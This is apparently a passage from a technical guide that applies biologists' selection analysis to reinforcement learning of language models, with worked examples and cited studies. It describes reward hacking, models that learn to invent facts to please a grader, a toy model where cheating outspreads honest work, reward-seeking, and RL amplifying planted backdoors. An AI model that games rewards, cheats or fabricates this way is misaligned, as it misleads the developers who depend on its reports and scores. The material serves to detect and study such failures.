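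In a simple example, the developers' intended fitness is 0.10z − 0.15z², where z is the amount of detail in an answer in standard deviations. This peaks at z = 0.33. The grader overvalues detail and adds 0.20z + 0.05z², so the reward is 0.30z − 0.10z², which peaks at z = 1.5.

| Detail (z) | Intended fitness | Training reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.017 | 0.089 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.156 |
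| 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | −0.19 | 0.225 |

As training adds detail, the reward and intended fitness both rise at first. Beyond 0.33, the reward keeps rising while intended fitness falls, losing all of its initial gain by 0.67. A regression on the reward alone would correctly show an intermediate optimum at 1.5, but we could not learn from it that 1.5 is far too much detail.

#### Regressing the gap

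We can also subtract the trusted score from the reward and regress the difference on the traits. In the example, this gives a slope of 0.20 and a γ of 0.10, exactly what the grader added. Regressing the difference usually gives smaller standard errors than comparing two separate regressions, because much of the variation the two scores share cancels out.

The two scores need a common unit first, since a reward of 1 may mean different things from different graders. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation on one fixed set of answers. Peak locations don't depend on the unit, so we can compare them without this step.

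The subsample sent to the experts should be random within each prompt, because choosing the answers on which two graders disagree most would exaggerate the gap. To use the other rollouts too, we can estimate the reward's gradients from all rollouts, then subtract the gap's gradients as estimated from the subsample. This estimates the trusted gradients more precisely than the subsample alone if the reward and the experts' scores are closely related.

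The trusted score also has errors, which affect its gradients in the same way as errors in the record. For example, before blaming a grader for favouring long answers, we should check that the trusted score isn't biased against them. Developers also need a new judge once they start using the trusted score in training. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a second judge to decide how much to trust a rubric score during training, then evaluates the result with a third.

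#### Why one correlation is not enough

A quicker check is to treat the trusted score as a trait and use its covariance with the advantage to predict whether it will rise or fall. Ye and Benton used a version of this check and estimate that measuring the agreement between two graders clearly takes about 1,000 expert grades. Agreement fell during training, so one measurement at the start is not enough. They also found that the expert's score sometimes fell even though the two graders' scores were positively correlated.

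In the example with detail, the reward and intended fitness can be positively correlated even when they favour opposite changes. Suppose the amount of detail, z, is normally distributed across answers, and its mean has reached 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward then has a slope of +0.10 and intended fitness has a slope of −0.20, so training is adding detail when it should be removing it. Yet the two scores have a correlation of about +0.2, because both are low for answers with extreme amounts of detail. Measuring slopes and curvatures separately reveals the difference in direction.

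#### A gap is not the same as selection

A training reward can overvalue a behaviour without making it spread. Wang, Du and colleagues trained language models against two reward models (preference models whose scores serve as the reward), one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Their trusted score was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other answers on the trusted score, but about the same on the training reward.

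The gap is large, but the tendency to follow wrong suggestions hardly changed during training. The reward neither penalized nor favoured such answers. Developers can use the gradient of the training reward to predict which behaviours will spread, and the gap to judge whether they should be concerned.

The results for inventing facts depended on the reward model. The Qwen-based reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and the models trained on it made up details for 97% to 100% of questions about things that don't exist. The Llama-based one gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Models trained on it invented details for only 17% to 30% of those questions, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

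### Over-optimization of reward models

*Over-optimization* is training so hard on an imperfect reward that the true quality of the answers stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized answers against the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell.

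They described the gold score, R, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and for reinforcement learning, the curves were

R = d(a − bd)
R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). It resembles a fitness curve with an intermediate optimum, but its horizontal axis shows how far the model has moved, not the amount of any trait. Developers can therefore use it to judge roughly when to stop, but not to identify which behaviour causes the decline.

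Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise cannot explain the fall. If the training reward is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score rises with the reward at a rate of

Var(gold) ÷ [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

This is always positive, so more optimization would keep raising the gold score, but by less than the reward suggests. The gold score can fall only if the noise has some other distribution or the error is related to the answers' behaviour. Regressing the gap on traits tests for such a relationship.

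#### Where reward and quality part company

In recent training runs, the training score and a more trusted measure have diverged at different points. In a run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and the measures diverged almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so these would be obvious traits to include in the regression.

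In Wang, Du and colleagues' runs, quality mostly levelled off rather than falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Even so, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the trusted score.

The researchers also ran something close to a gap regression, comparing answers to the same prompt at the same stage of training and estimating how the gap rose with the logarithm of length. This slope multiplied by the growth in log length accounted for 14% to 30% of the unmatched gain. The slope may include the effects of formatting, which often accompanies length. In one set of runs, removing the formatting and rescoring the answers eliminated 35% of the unmatched gain. Length and the behaviours that the researchers could remove by simple rules explained at most about half of the unmatched gain, so traits that these measures missed must account for much of the gap.

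The amount of data behind a reward model limits how far it is worth training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more true reward and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only about 12%. If a reward model has little data behind it, developers should compare it with the trusted score early and often.

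#### Adding a known bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge and recorded when training began to exploit them. Each bias gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. The model began to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478.

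The bonus was always the same size, so something else must have determined when exploitation began. Over the first 60 steps, the researchers measured how much more common each feature was in good answers than in poor ones. On an instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and exploitation began only at step 478.

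We would expect this pattern from the selection differential. A feature that accompanies good answers gains from both the genuine reward and the bonus, while for a feature that accompanies poor answers, the bonus must first make up for the lower genuine reward. With only six cases, though, the pattern could have other causes.

### When no regression can help

Without a trusted score, we cannot tell whether training favours the right behaviours. Even perfect agreement between the gradients from ω and from the reward would only confirm that the update followed the reward.

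A second score doesn't help if it misses the same errors. Wang, Du and colleagues used two reward models in training, and neither could tell when an answer had adopted a user's mistake. Comparing the two would have shown little or no gap, and the problem appeared only when the researchers compared them with the larger models. Rewarding the lower of the two scores didn't help either. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the untrained model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% after training on one reward model alone.

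The regression also can't detect a flaw that never appears in the sampled answers. If a behaviour occurs in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. If we find none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. A long training run may generate millions of answers, so the model could still produce the behaviour and learn it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also use rarity to explain why the model never exploited the bonus in two settings. A bonus of 0.5 for a feature found in half of all answers contributes 0.125 to the covariance between reward and the feature. If the feature appears in one answer in 1,000, the bonus contributes only 0.0005. The reward is equally flawed in both cases, but selection has very little variation to act on while the feature is rare.

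Developers can look for such flaws by writing prompts that bring out the behaviour. Wang, Du and colleagues asked about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things, because such things rarely came up in their ordinary prompts. Among answers written before reinforcement learning, the Qwen-based reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. This gap would have been enough to warn the developers before training began, but only because someone had thought to ask about things that don't exist.

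## Following selection from checkpoint to checkpoint

A selection gradient calculated from the reward describes which behaviours training favours at one checkpoint. How much a behaviour changes by the next checkpoint also depends on how updating on the sampled rollouts affects everything else the model might write. Biologists face a similar problem when they try to predict evolution from selection, and their attempts have had mixed results.

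### Selection and response in animals

Selection determines which animals become parents, but their offspring change only as far as the favoured traits are heritable. For a single trait, biologists use the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, h² is the share of the trait's variance that parents pass on through their genes, and R is the *response*, the change in the average from one generation to the next. For several traits the equation becomes

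R = Gβ

where G is a table of heritable variances and covariances.

Suppose that heavier birds and earlier breeders both leave more young, with gradients of 0.2 for body mass and 0.3 for early breeding, and that the two traits are uncorrelated in the population. Their heritable variances are 0.4 and 0.5, but genes for high mass tend to delay breeding, so the heritable covariance is −0.3. The responses are

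mass: (0.4 × 0.2) + (−0.3 × 0.3) = −0.01
early breeding: (−0.3 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.09

Weighted by their number of young, the parents are 0.2 standard deviations heavier than average, but the next generation is slightly lighter than the previous one.

The breeder's equation usually works well in laboratories and on farms, but not in the wild. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* lists several reasons. The trait may be genetically correlated with traits that nobody measured. Changing conditions can alter both heritability and selection. A trait can also evolve while a change in the environment pushes its average the other way, which hides the response.

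Body mass is the best-known trait for which the predicted evolution failed to appear. According to *Bigger Is Fitter?*, selection almost universally favours heavier animals, and the average heritability of mass across 151 estimates is 0.33. With the average published gradient of 0.16, animals should gain about 0.05 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in 19 generations. The study instead found that a wild rodent population was evolving to become lighter, and that the decline was adaptive. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* (O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues, 2019) describes Atlantic salmon in which a heritable trait stayed the same despite apparent directional selection.

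Some predictions do better. In *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird*, the breeder's equation predicted that common terns would evolve to arrive 0.018 standard deviations earlier per generation. A second method, based on the genetic covariance between arrival date and fitness, predicted 0.001. Both matched the direction of the genetic change the researchers estimated. The researchers call the two predictions "largely concordant", which seems generous, since one is 18 times the other and the smaller one's 95% interval includes zero.

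### How an update spreads between answers

If we measure fitness with the probability ratio ω, we don't need a counterpart to G. We calculate ω after the update, so the selection differential for any trait of the text equals the response. The two differ when we instead use the advantage to predict an update that hasn't happened yet.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for what fills it. Let Uᵢ be the list of numbers that shows how sharply the log-probability of answer i rises with each of the model's adjustable parameters. Training on another answer, j, moves the parameters by ηAⱼUⱼ, where η is the learning rate and Aⱼ is the advantage. For a small step, this changes the log-probability of answer i by approximately

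ηAⱼKᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

K is called a *kernel*. It is positive when two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways, so that reinforcing one also reinforces the other. It is negative when reinforcing one suppresses the other, and close to zero when reinforcing one has little effect on the other.

Averaging over all the answers gives the change in any trait z of the text:

change in mean ≈ η × average of (zᵢ × Kᵢⱼ × Aⱼ)

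where i and j are answers sampled independently from the current model. The advantage supplies the selection, and K does the job that G does in animals.

Huang and colleagues measured K for pairs of correct answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test. They had another model sort the answers by solution method. K was much higher for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was close to zero or negative. So rewarding one algebraic solution makes other algebraic solutions more likely, including ones the model has never written.

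This spillover can reach prompts outside the training set. Suppose half of a model's emails have headings, and training rewards headings in mathematics answers. Let K be 0.2 between a mathematics answer with headings and an email with headings, and −0.2 between the same answer and an email without them. With η = 0.1 and an advantage of 1, one update raises the share of emails with headings from 50% to 51%. If K stayed the same, 50 such updates would raise it to 88%, even though no email was scored during training. Spillover may also explain why the agent began duplicating its diary entries after earning points for messages.

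A selection analysis on the training prompts would miss the change in the emails. To detect it, we have to sample emails from one checkpoint and calculate ω for them under the next.

Huang and colleagues also argue that spillover eventually destroys variation. They call a group of answers that rise and fall together a *strategy*, and prove that, under certain idealized conditions, GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all of the probability for each question on one strategy. They attribute sudden falls in accuracy late in training to this concentration. To detect it early, they use an index of how much the rollouts in a group push the model's outputs in the same direction, which is 1 when the rollouts are unrelated. In their runs, the index passed a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. A rising index would also be a useful warning for a selection analysis, because once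 a single strategy is left, traits that differ between strategies stop varying and we can no longer estimate their gradients.

### Why rare behaviours respond slowly

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, borrows from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become. Suppose a share π of rollouts show the behaviour, and their rewards average g standard deviations above those of other rollouts on the same prompt. The average advantage is then (1 − π)g with the behaviour and −πg without it. An ordinary gradient step changes the score of each kind of rollout in proportion to its share times its average advantage, which is +π(1 − π)g for one kind and −π(1 − π)g for the other. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the behaviour, so

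change in log-odds ∝ 2gπ(1 − π)

The factor π(1 − π) is the variance of a yes/no trait, which is 0.25 when half the rollouts show the behaviour and about 0.01 when 1% do. For the same advantage in reward, the log-odds move about 25 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. Converting log-odds back into a share of rollouts multiplies the change by π(1 − π) again, so the share changes in proportion to the square of the variance. Under a natural gradient, the log-odds would change at the same speed however rare the behaviour was.

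Integrating the two rules shows how much this matters. The time units are arbitrary, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Starting share | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 6.9 |

With ordinary gradients, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes eight or nine times as long to spread. Real networks share parameters between behaviours, so a rare behaviour can spread faster if it resembles a common behaviour that training rewards.

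Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how training can favour a lower-reward behaviour for a while because it is more common. In one example, a model can attempt tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. Suppose that at first 30% of rollouts are honest attempts, 2% cheat and 68% earn nothing. The average reward is 0.26, so honest attempts have an advantage of 0.54 and cheating has an advantage of 0.74. Multiplying each advantage by the behaviour's share of rollouts gives 0.162 for honest attempts and 0.015 for cheating, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts. Later, when 90% of rollouts are honest, 9% cheat and 1% earn nothing, the average reward is 0.81. The products are now −0.009 for honest attempts and +0.017 for cheating, so cheating spreads at the expense of honest attempts. In this model, training with ordinary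 gradients always ends up at the behaviour with the highest reward if it continues for long enough.

These products are selection differentials, because the covariance between the advantage and a yes/no trait equals the trait's share times its average advantage. The differential for honest attempts has changed sign even though the reward rule hasn't changed. The selection gradients, which are the slopes from a regression of reward on both behaviours, would be 0.8 and 1 at both times. So when a differential reverses during a run, we should check the gradients before concluding that the reward rule has changed.

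### Predicting a run from its first checkpoint

If the equation holds, developers can measure π and g before training starts and predict which behaviours will spread. Reflection did this with a few dozen groups of scored rollouts. The only other unknown is the learning speed, which the team fitted to one completed run and reused for the others.

The same approach predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward among rollouts on the same prompt. If ω is 1 plus a multiple of the advantage, the gain in average reward is proportional to the covariance of the advantage with the reward. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so this covariance is the variance divided by the standard deviation, which equals the standard deviation. For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 at a pass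 rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%, so the predicted gain shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%.

Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains for each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The obvious alternative predictor, the share of tasks that the model can solve at least once in several attempts, correlated at only 0.46. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also reports that the behaviour equation correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and templated answers.

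Early measurements work less well when a behaviour spreads indirectly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models to write lists of invented words or numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed or further trained to prefer one animal, judged the lists and rewarded those to which it assigned the highest probability. They paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. Lists that contained the animals' names got the lowest score in their group. After 80 updates, they tested which of the two animals each model favoured.

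Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a preliminary check. In 17 of the other 46, the model's preference shifted detectably towards its judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and in several combinations the model's actual choices hardly changed. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared.

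A selection analysis of the lists could not have found this change in preference, because the lists never mention animals, so a preference between animals has no variance in them. The preference changed through spillover, which happens when some lists depend on the same parameters as the preference. If the judge happens to favour those lists, reinforcing them changes the preference too.

Before training, Kim and Choi measured how strongly the animal influenced the judge's scores, one of two quantities that ought to predict the shift. This influence was clearly above zero in 45 of the 46 combinations, but its size did not predict which models would shift, and they call the starting value "a diagnostic, not a predictor". In one combination that did shift, the influence was no larger than noise at the start and grew during training.

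The other was whether the judge favoured lists that would move the model's preference. This worked better overall, since combinations with values near zero tended not to shift, but it predicted the size of the shift poorly. Among six combinations with the same model, judge type and kind of list, the one with the lowest starting value (0.064) shifted the most (0.082). The one with the highest starting value (0.245) shifted by 0.027, which was not distinguishable from zero. In some combinations, the relationship reversed during training. Kim and Choi also note that AdamW rescales each step, so their formula describes the direction of the first update rather than the change that training produces.

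The same measurements did predict where rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness would pass from judge to model. So a first measurement is worth making to help choose which behaviours to watch during the run, but it doesn't replace watching them.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team verified it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address them.

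Diverse training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes a model more likely to become *reward-seeking*, meaning that it works out what will be rewarded and does that. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

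Such a line could arise because rare behaviours respond slowly. Suppose a run divides 10,000 updates equally among 100 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets 100 useful updates, while reward-seeking, which helps in all of them, gets 10,000. With ordinary gradients, the number of useful updates a behaviour needs to spread is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share, so reward-seeking could start about 100 times rarer than each specialized habit and still spread by the same point in the run.

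A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that varied training favours reward-seeking only if updates in one environment carry over to the others. This means the kernel K must be large between reward-seeking answers in different environments. If K is close to zero, reward-seeking in a coding task and in a writing task are effectively separate behaviours, and varied training gives neither an advantage. Developers could estimate the carry-over by training in one environment for a few updates and calculating ω in the others.

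### Reweighting old outputs or reaching new ones

*PRICE-RL*, a training algorithm for designing biological sequences such as proteins, uses a different division. It splits every update into a selection term, which shifts probability among sequences that the model already produces, and a transmission term, which moves the model towards new kinds of sequence. If gS and gT are the two parts, the algorithm monitors

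ρ = |gS| ÷ (|gS| + |gT|)

and adjusts training to keep ρ near a target. The target depends on how quickly the reward changes between similar sequences.

"Transmission" means something different here than in Soubki and colleagues' equation. There, it covers only changes in the score of the same answer, so it stays at zero for text even if the model starts writing answers unlike any it wrote before.

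In tests on 149,361 variants of a protein, PRICE-RL matched another algorithm when each could measure 500 variants, and beat it by 12.4% when each could measure 8,000. The same ratio ρ also serves as an alarm for reward hacking. In a test with a deliberately poor reward, it went off before an alarm based on the variance of that reward in all 16 runs, by an average of 18.6 rounds. An earlier alarm is useful only if it doesn't also go off in healthy runs, so developers who adapt it to language models should test it on those too. The two parts add up to the whole update by construction, so the fact that their sum matches the update is no evidence that ρ detects hacking.

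### Adding up the intervals

To follow selection through a run, we have to repeat the analysis at each checkpoint.

1. Before starting, choose a fixed set of prompts, a fixed judge and one standard deviation per trait from the first checkpoint.
2. At each checkpoint, sample fresh rollouts and estimate S, β and γ for the interval up to the next checkpoint.
3. Estimate the trait covariances, P, again each time, because selection changes them.
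4. Add up the values of S. The total should match the difference between the first and last averages in separate samples.
5. Record where the estimated peak lies on the fixed scale (the current mean minus β/γ), as well as its distance from the mean.

Step 4 uses S because gradients can't be added across intervals. Suppose that in each of three intervals, checking one's work has a gradient of 0.20 and hedging a gradient of zero, but the covariance between them changes.

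| Interval | Variance of each trait | Covariance | S for hedging | S for checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Second | 1 | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The gradients add up to zero for hedging and 0.60 for checking. Multiplying these totals by the covariances from the first checkpoint would give a predicted rise in hedging of 0.36, six times the actual rise.

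Comparing only the first and last checkpoints causes a different error. The total differentials are correct, but converting them to gradients with the first checkpoint's covariances gives (0.06 − 0.6 × 0.45) ÷ 0.64 = −0.33 for hedging. Training would appear to have selected against hedging, although it did not in any of the three intervals.

Soubki and colleagues define a positive hitchhiker as an unrewarded trait whose average covariance with ω over a run is above zero. This average is a reasonable summary of the whole run, but it would be zero for a trait that rose and then fell back, so the running total is worth plotting too. Sampling errors accumulate in that total. If the errors in 100 intervals are independent and each interval has a standard error of 0.005, the total has a standard error of 0.05.

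#### Combining curvature

Curvature needs an extra term. Let C be the covariance of relative fitness with the squared distance from the current mean. Over one interval,

new variance = old variance + C − S²

The changes in variance add up from one interval to the next, but the values of C do not. For two intervals,

total C = C₁ + C₂ + 2S₁S₂

Suppose fitness rises in a straight line in both intervals, so that C₁ and C₂ are zero, and S is 0.3 in each. The total C is then 0.18. For a trait that starts out normal with a variance of 1, a regression over the whole period would give a γ of 0.18, which looks like disruptive selection. This happens because an answer's fitness over two intervals is the product of its fitness in each, and the product of two rising lines curves upwards. With many intervals, there is a product like this for every pair.

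When we pool prompts, the S² in the variance formula has to be the average of each prompt's squared shift. If answers get longer by 0.3 on half of the prompts and shorter by 0.3 on the other half, the average shift is zero, but the correction is still 0.09. Measuring the within-prompt variance directly at every checkpoint avoids the problem.

### Recognizing an approach to an optimum

If training moves a trait towards a fixed intermediate optimum, β should shrink towards zero as the average approaches the peak, while γ should become or stay negative. The peak should stay at the same trait value, as in the bell-curve example. A series of checkpoints is better evidence than any single checkpoint, because other processes could also bring β to zero, but they produce different patterns over time.

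| Process | β over the series | Estimated peak | Most useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach to a fixed optimum | Shrinks as the mean approaches the peak | Stays put | Reward falls on both sides of the peak |
| Moving optimum | May level off above or below zero | Keeps moving ahead of the mean | Track the peak on the fixed scale |
| Drift | Varies in sign | Nothing consistent | Regress reward on fresh rollouts |
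| Changed reward | Jumps when the rule changes | May jump | Score the same rollouts with both rules |
| Changed prompt mix | Changes with the mix | May move | Estimate β separately for each kind of prompt |

An optimum can move because the model improves. For example, a model that makes fewer mistakes may need less checking, so the best answer length might fall during the run. Suppose the best value moves by 0.01 standard deviations per update, and each update closes 5% of the gap between the average and the best value. The average will then settle 0.2 standard deviations behind, so β never reaches zero. An analyst who looked only at β would see steady directional selection and miss the optimum.

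Drift is change through chance. In a small batch, longer answers may happen to earn more reward even if length has no effect on reward, and the update will then make answers longer. ω will correctly show that length increased, and so will the advantages of the rollouts in that batch. To find out whether the reward favours length in general, we have to sample new rollouts from the same checkpoint, score them, and check whether longer answers still earn more.

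Drift in a network can also reinforce itself. Geodesic simulated two actions with equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, and found that sampling alone could send runs towards one or the other. Once one action is ahead, ordinary gradients widen its lead, because they favour the more common of two equally rewarded actions. A trait can therefore keep spreading for many checkpoints without earning more reward than the alternative. ω will then show steady selection between the two actions, even though the advantage shows none. In Geodesic's simulations, larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs.

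Developers can easily identify a changed reward if they saved both versions of the rule, but a changed prompt mix is easier to overlook because many developers alter it gradually. Suppose longer answers have a gradient of +0.20 on hard prompts and −0.10 on easy ones. As the share of easy prompts rises from half to two thirds to 80%, the overall gradient falls from +0.05 to zero to −0.04. This series would look much like an approach to an optimum followed by a slight overshoot, even though the gradients on hard and easy prompts stayed the same.

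Measurement error can create the appearance of an optimum too. Suppose we estimate each S by subtracting one checkpoint's sampled average from the next checkpoint's, and plot S against the earlier average. If the earlier average is too high by chance, S will be too low, and vice versa. The plot will slope downwards and cross zero in the middle, as if something were pulling the trait back towards an optimum, even when the true average isn't changing. Using one set of rollouts to estimate the average and another to estimate S removes this false pattern.

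## Checking the result with sample size, known answers and interventions

False patterns like this one are easy to produce and hard to spot in a finished analysis, so it helps to work out beforehand how many rollouts the analysis needs and to test the method on a reward whose effects we already know.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose half of the rollouts pass and we treat passing as fitness. Relative fitness is then 2 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which gives it a standard deviation, σ, of 1. If the trait is standardized and normal and selection is weak, the standard errors from n independent rollouts are approximately

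standard error of β = σ ÷ √n
standard error of γ = √2 × σ ÷ √n

The √2 arises because the square of a standard normal variable has a variance of 2. The coefficient of the squared term therefore has a standard error of σ ÷ √(2n), and γ is twice that coefficient.

We have an 80% chance of detecting a gradient at the usual 5% significance level when the gradient is 2.8 times its standard error. Reaching that ratio takes about 785 rollouts for a β of 0.1 and 1,570 for a γ of −0.1. Both effects are modest. A β of 0.1 means the pass rate rises by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. With a γ of −0.1 and a peak at the mean, the pass rate is only 2.5 points lower one standard deviation from the peak.

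Real analyses need more rollouts. Subtracting prompt averages from groups of eight rollouts uses up an eighth of the data, and a trait score with a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubles the number of rollouts needed to estimate γ. Together, these raise the requirement from 1,570 rollouts to about 3,700. If only 10% of rollouts pass, σ² is 9 instead of 1, so detecting gradients of the same size takes nine times as many rollouts.

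Showing that there is an intermediate optimum also requires showing that fitness falls beyond the peak, which is harder than finding a significant γ. For the same γ of −0.1, this takes about 3,600 rollouts if the peak is at the mean and 37,000 if it is one standard deviation above. These figures exclude the rollouts used to choose where to split the data. The higher peak requires more rollouts because only 16% of them lie beyond it, and most of those are so close to it that their fitness has barely dropped.

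Field biologists rarely have samples this large, so they miss most weak selection and overestimate the little they detect. With Lande and Arnold's 94 bugs, the chance of detecting a true γ of −0.1 is about 9%. An estimate would have to be beyond ±0.34 to be significant, so any significant estimate with the right sign would be at least 3.4 times the true value.

This may be one reason why biologists seldom find stabilizing selection, even though it is the standard explanation for species that hardly change over millions of years. The biologist Langerhans told NC State that decades of intense research have seldom turned up evidence of it in nature. *Solving the Paradox of Stasis* (Haller and Hendry, 2014) proposes that stabilizing selection is common but hard to detect.

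Stabilizing selection is hard to detect partly because it removes the extreme individuals that biologists would need to measure. Similarly, a training run that has settled on a best answer length produces few very short or very long answers. But rollouts are much easier to collect than measurements of birds, and a grader can score text from any checkpoint. We can therefore grade answers from an earlier checkpoint, where lengths varied more, to see whether the reward falls on both sides of the current average.

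### Too few prompts and too many tests

The formulas above assume independent rollouts. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty, but the gradient may still vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose longer answers do better on some prompts and worse on others, so the gradients average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Here are four ways to allocate 1,600 rollouts when σ is 1.

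| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Standard error of average β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.040 |

In the first row, a regression program that treats the rollouts as independent will report a standard error of 0.026. A test at the 5% level would then find selection about 22% of the time, even though the average gradient is zero. Resampling whole prompts gives the right standard error. The table also shows that once we have several rollouts per prompt, adding prompts is better than adding rollouts.

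Testing many traits can also produce many false positives. Twenty traits have 20 slopes, 20 squared terms and 190 cross-terms. Over 50 intervals between checkpoints, that makes 11,500 coefficients, and about 575 would be significant at the 5% level even if training favoured nothing.

Leaving out the cross-terms reduces the number of tests to 2,000. The strictest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A coefficient then has to be 4.2 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which takes about 3.3 times as many rollouts. That is feasible in many training runs. A more lenient approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This suits a search for behaviours to investigate further, where a few false leads do little harm.

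We can also average a trait's γ over all 50 intervals and test the average once. This uses all the data, but it could miss selection that reversed halfway through. Whichever approach we use, we should write down the traits and tests before looking at the results.

Researchers sometimes combine the gradients into a single measure of the total strength of selection, the length of the gradient vector:

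|β| = √(β₁² + β₂² + … )

The length of the selection gradient vector is biased upwards because squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel out. With 20 traits and a standard error of 0.03 for each, the length would typically be about 0.13 even without selection. A reader might mistake that for a real effect, because the average published gradient for a single trait is 0.16. Subtracting the sum of the squared standard errors from the squared length removes most of the bias. If the result is negative, the data give no evidence of selection.

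### Behaviours too rare to sample

Selection on rare behaviours takes far larger samples to detect. Suppose rollouts with a certain behaviour have a relative fitness 0.2 higher than rollouts without it. If half of the rollouts show the behaviour, 785 rollouts are enough to detect the difference, but if only 1% do, detecting it takes about 20,000.

If the behaviour never appears in the sample, we can't estimate its gradient, but it may still appear during training and be reinforced. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that planted behaviours can go from almost absent to common during ordinary reinforcement learning.

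Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) offer a way to estimate the risk in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on a puzzle game in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned that action everywhere or not at all, and they could predict which runs would learn it from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won. A run had an even chance of learning the action when that expected number was about 35.

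With eight rollouts per group, a behaviour that appears in one rollout in 10,000 and succeeds half the time would need about 700,000 rollouts to produce 35 winning groups, which a long run could easily generate. A sample of 1,570 rollouts would have an 85% chance of containing no examples of the behaviour. The threshold of 35 may not apply to large models, since the largest in the study had 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with the learning rate and the training method. The count remained a good predictor in all of those settings, so it is still worth calculating.

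A clean result for the sampled behaviours is therefore weak evidence about behaviours outside the sample. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly states, in discussing tests run before reinforcement learning, that most behaviours relevant to safety are already present at that stage, but that how common they are can change dramatically afterwards.

### Trying the method on a reward we built

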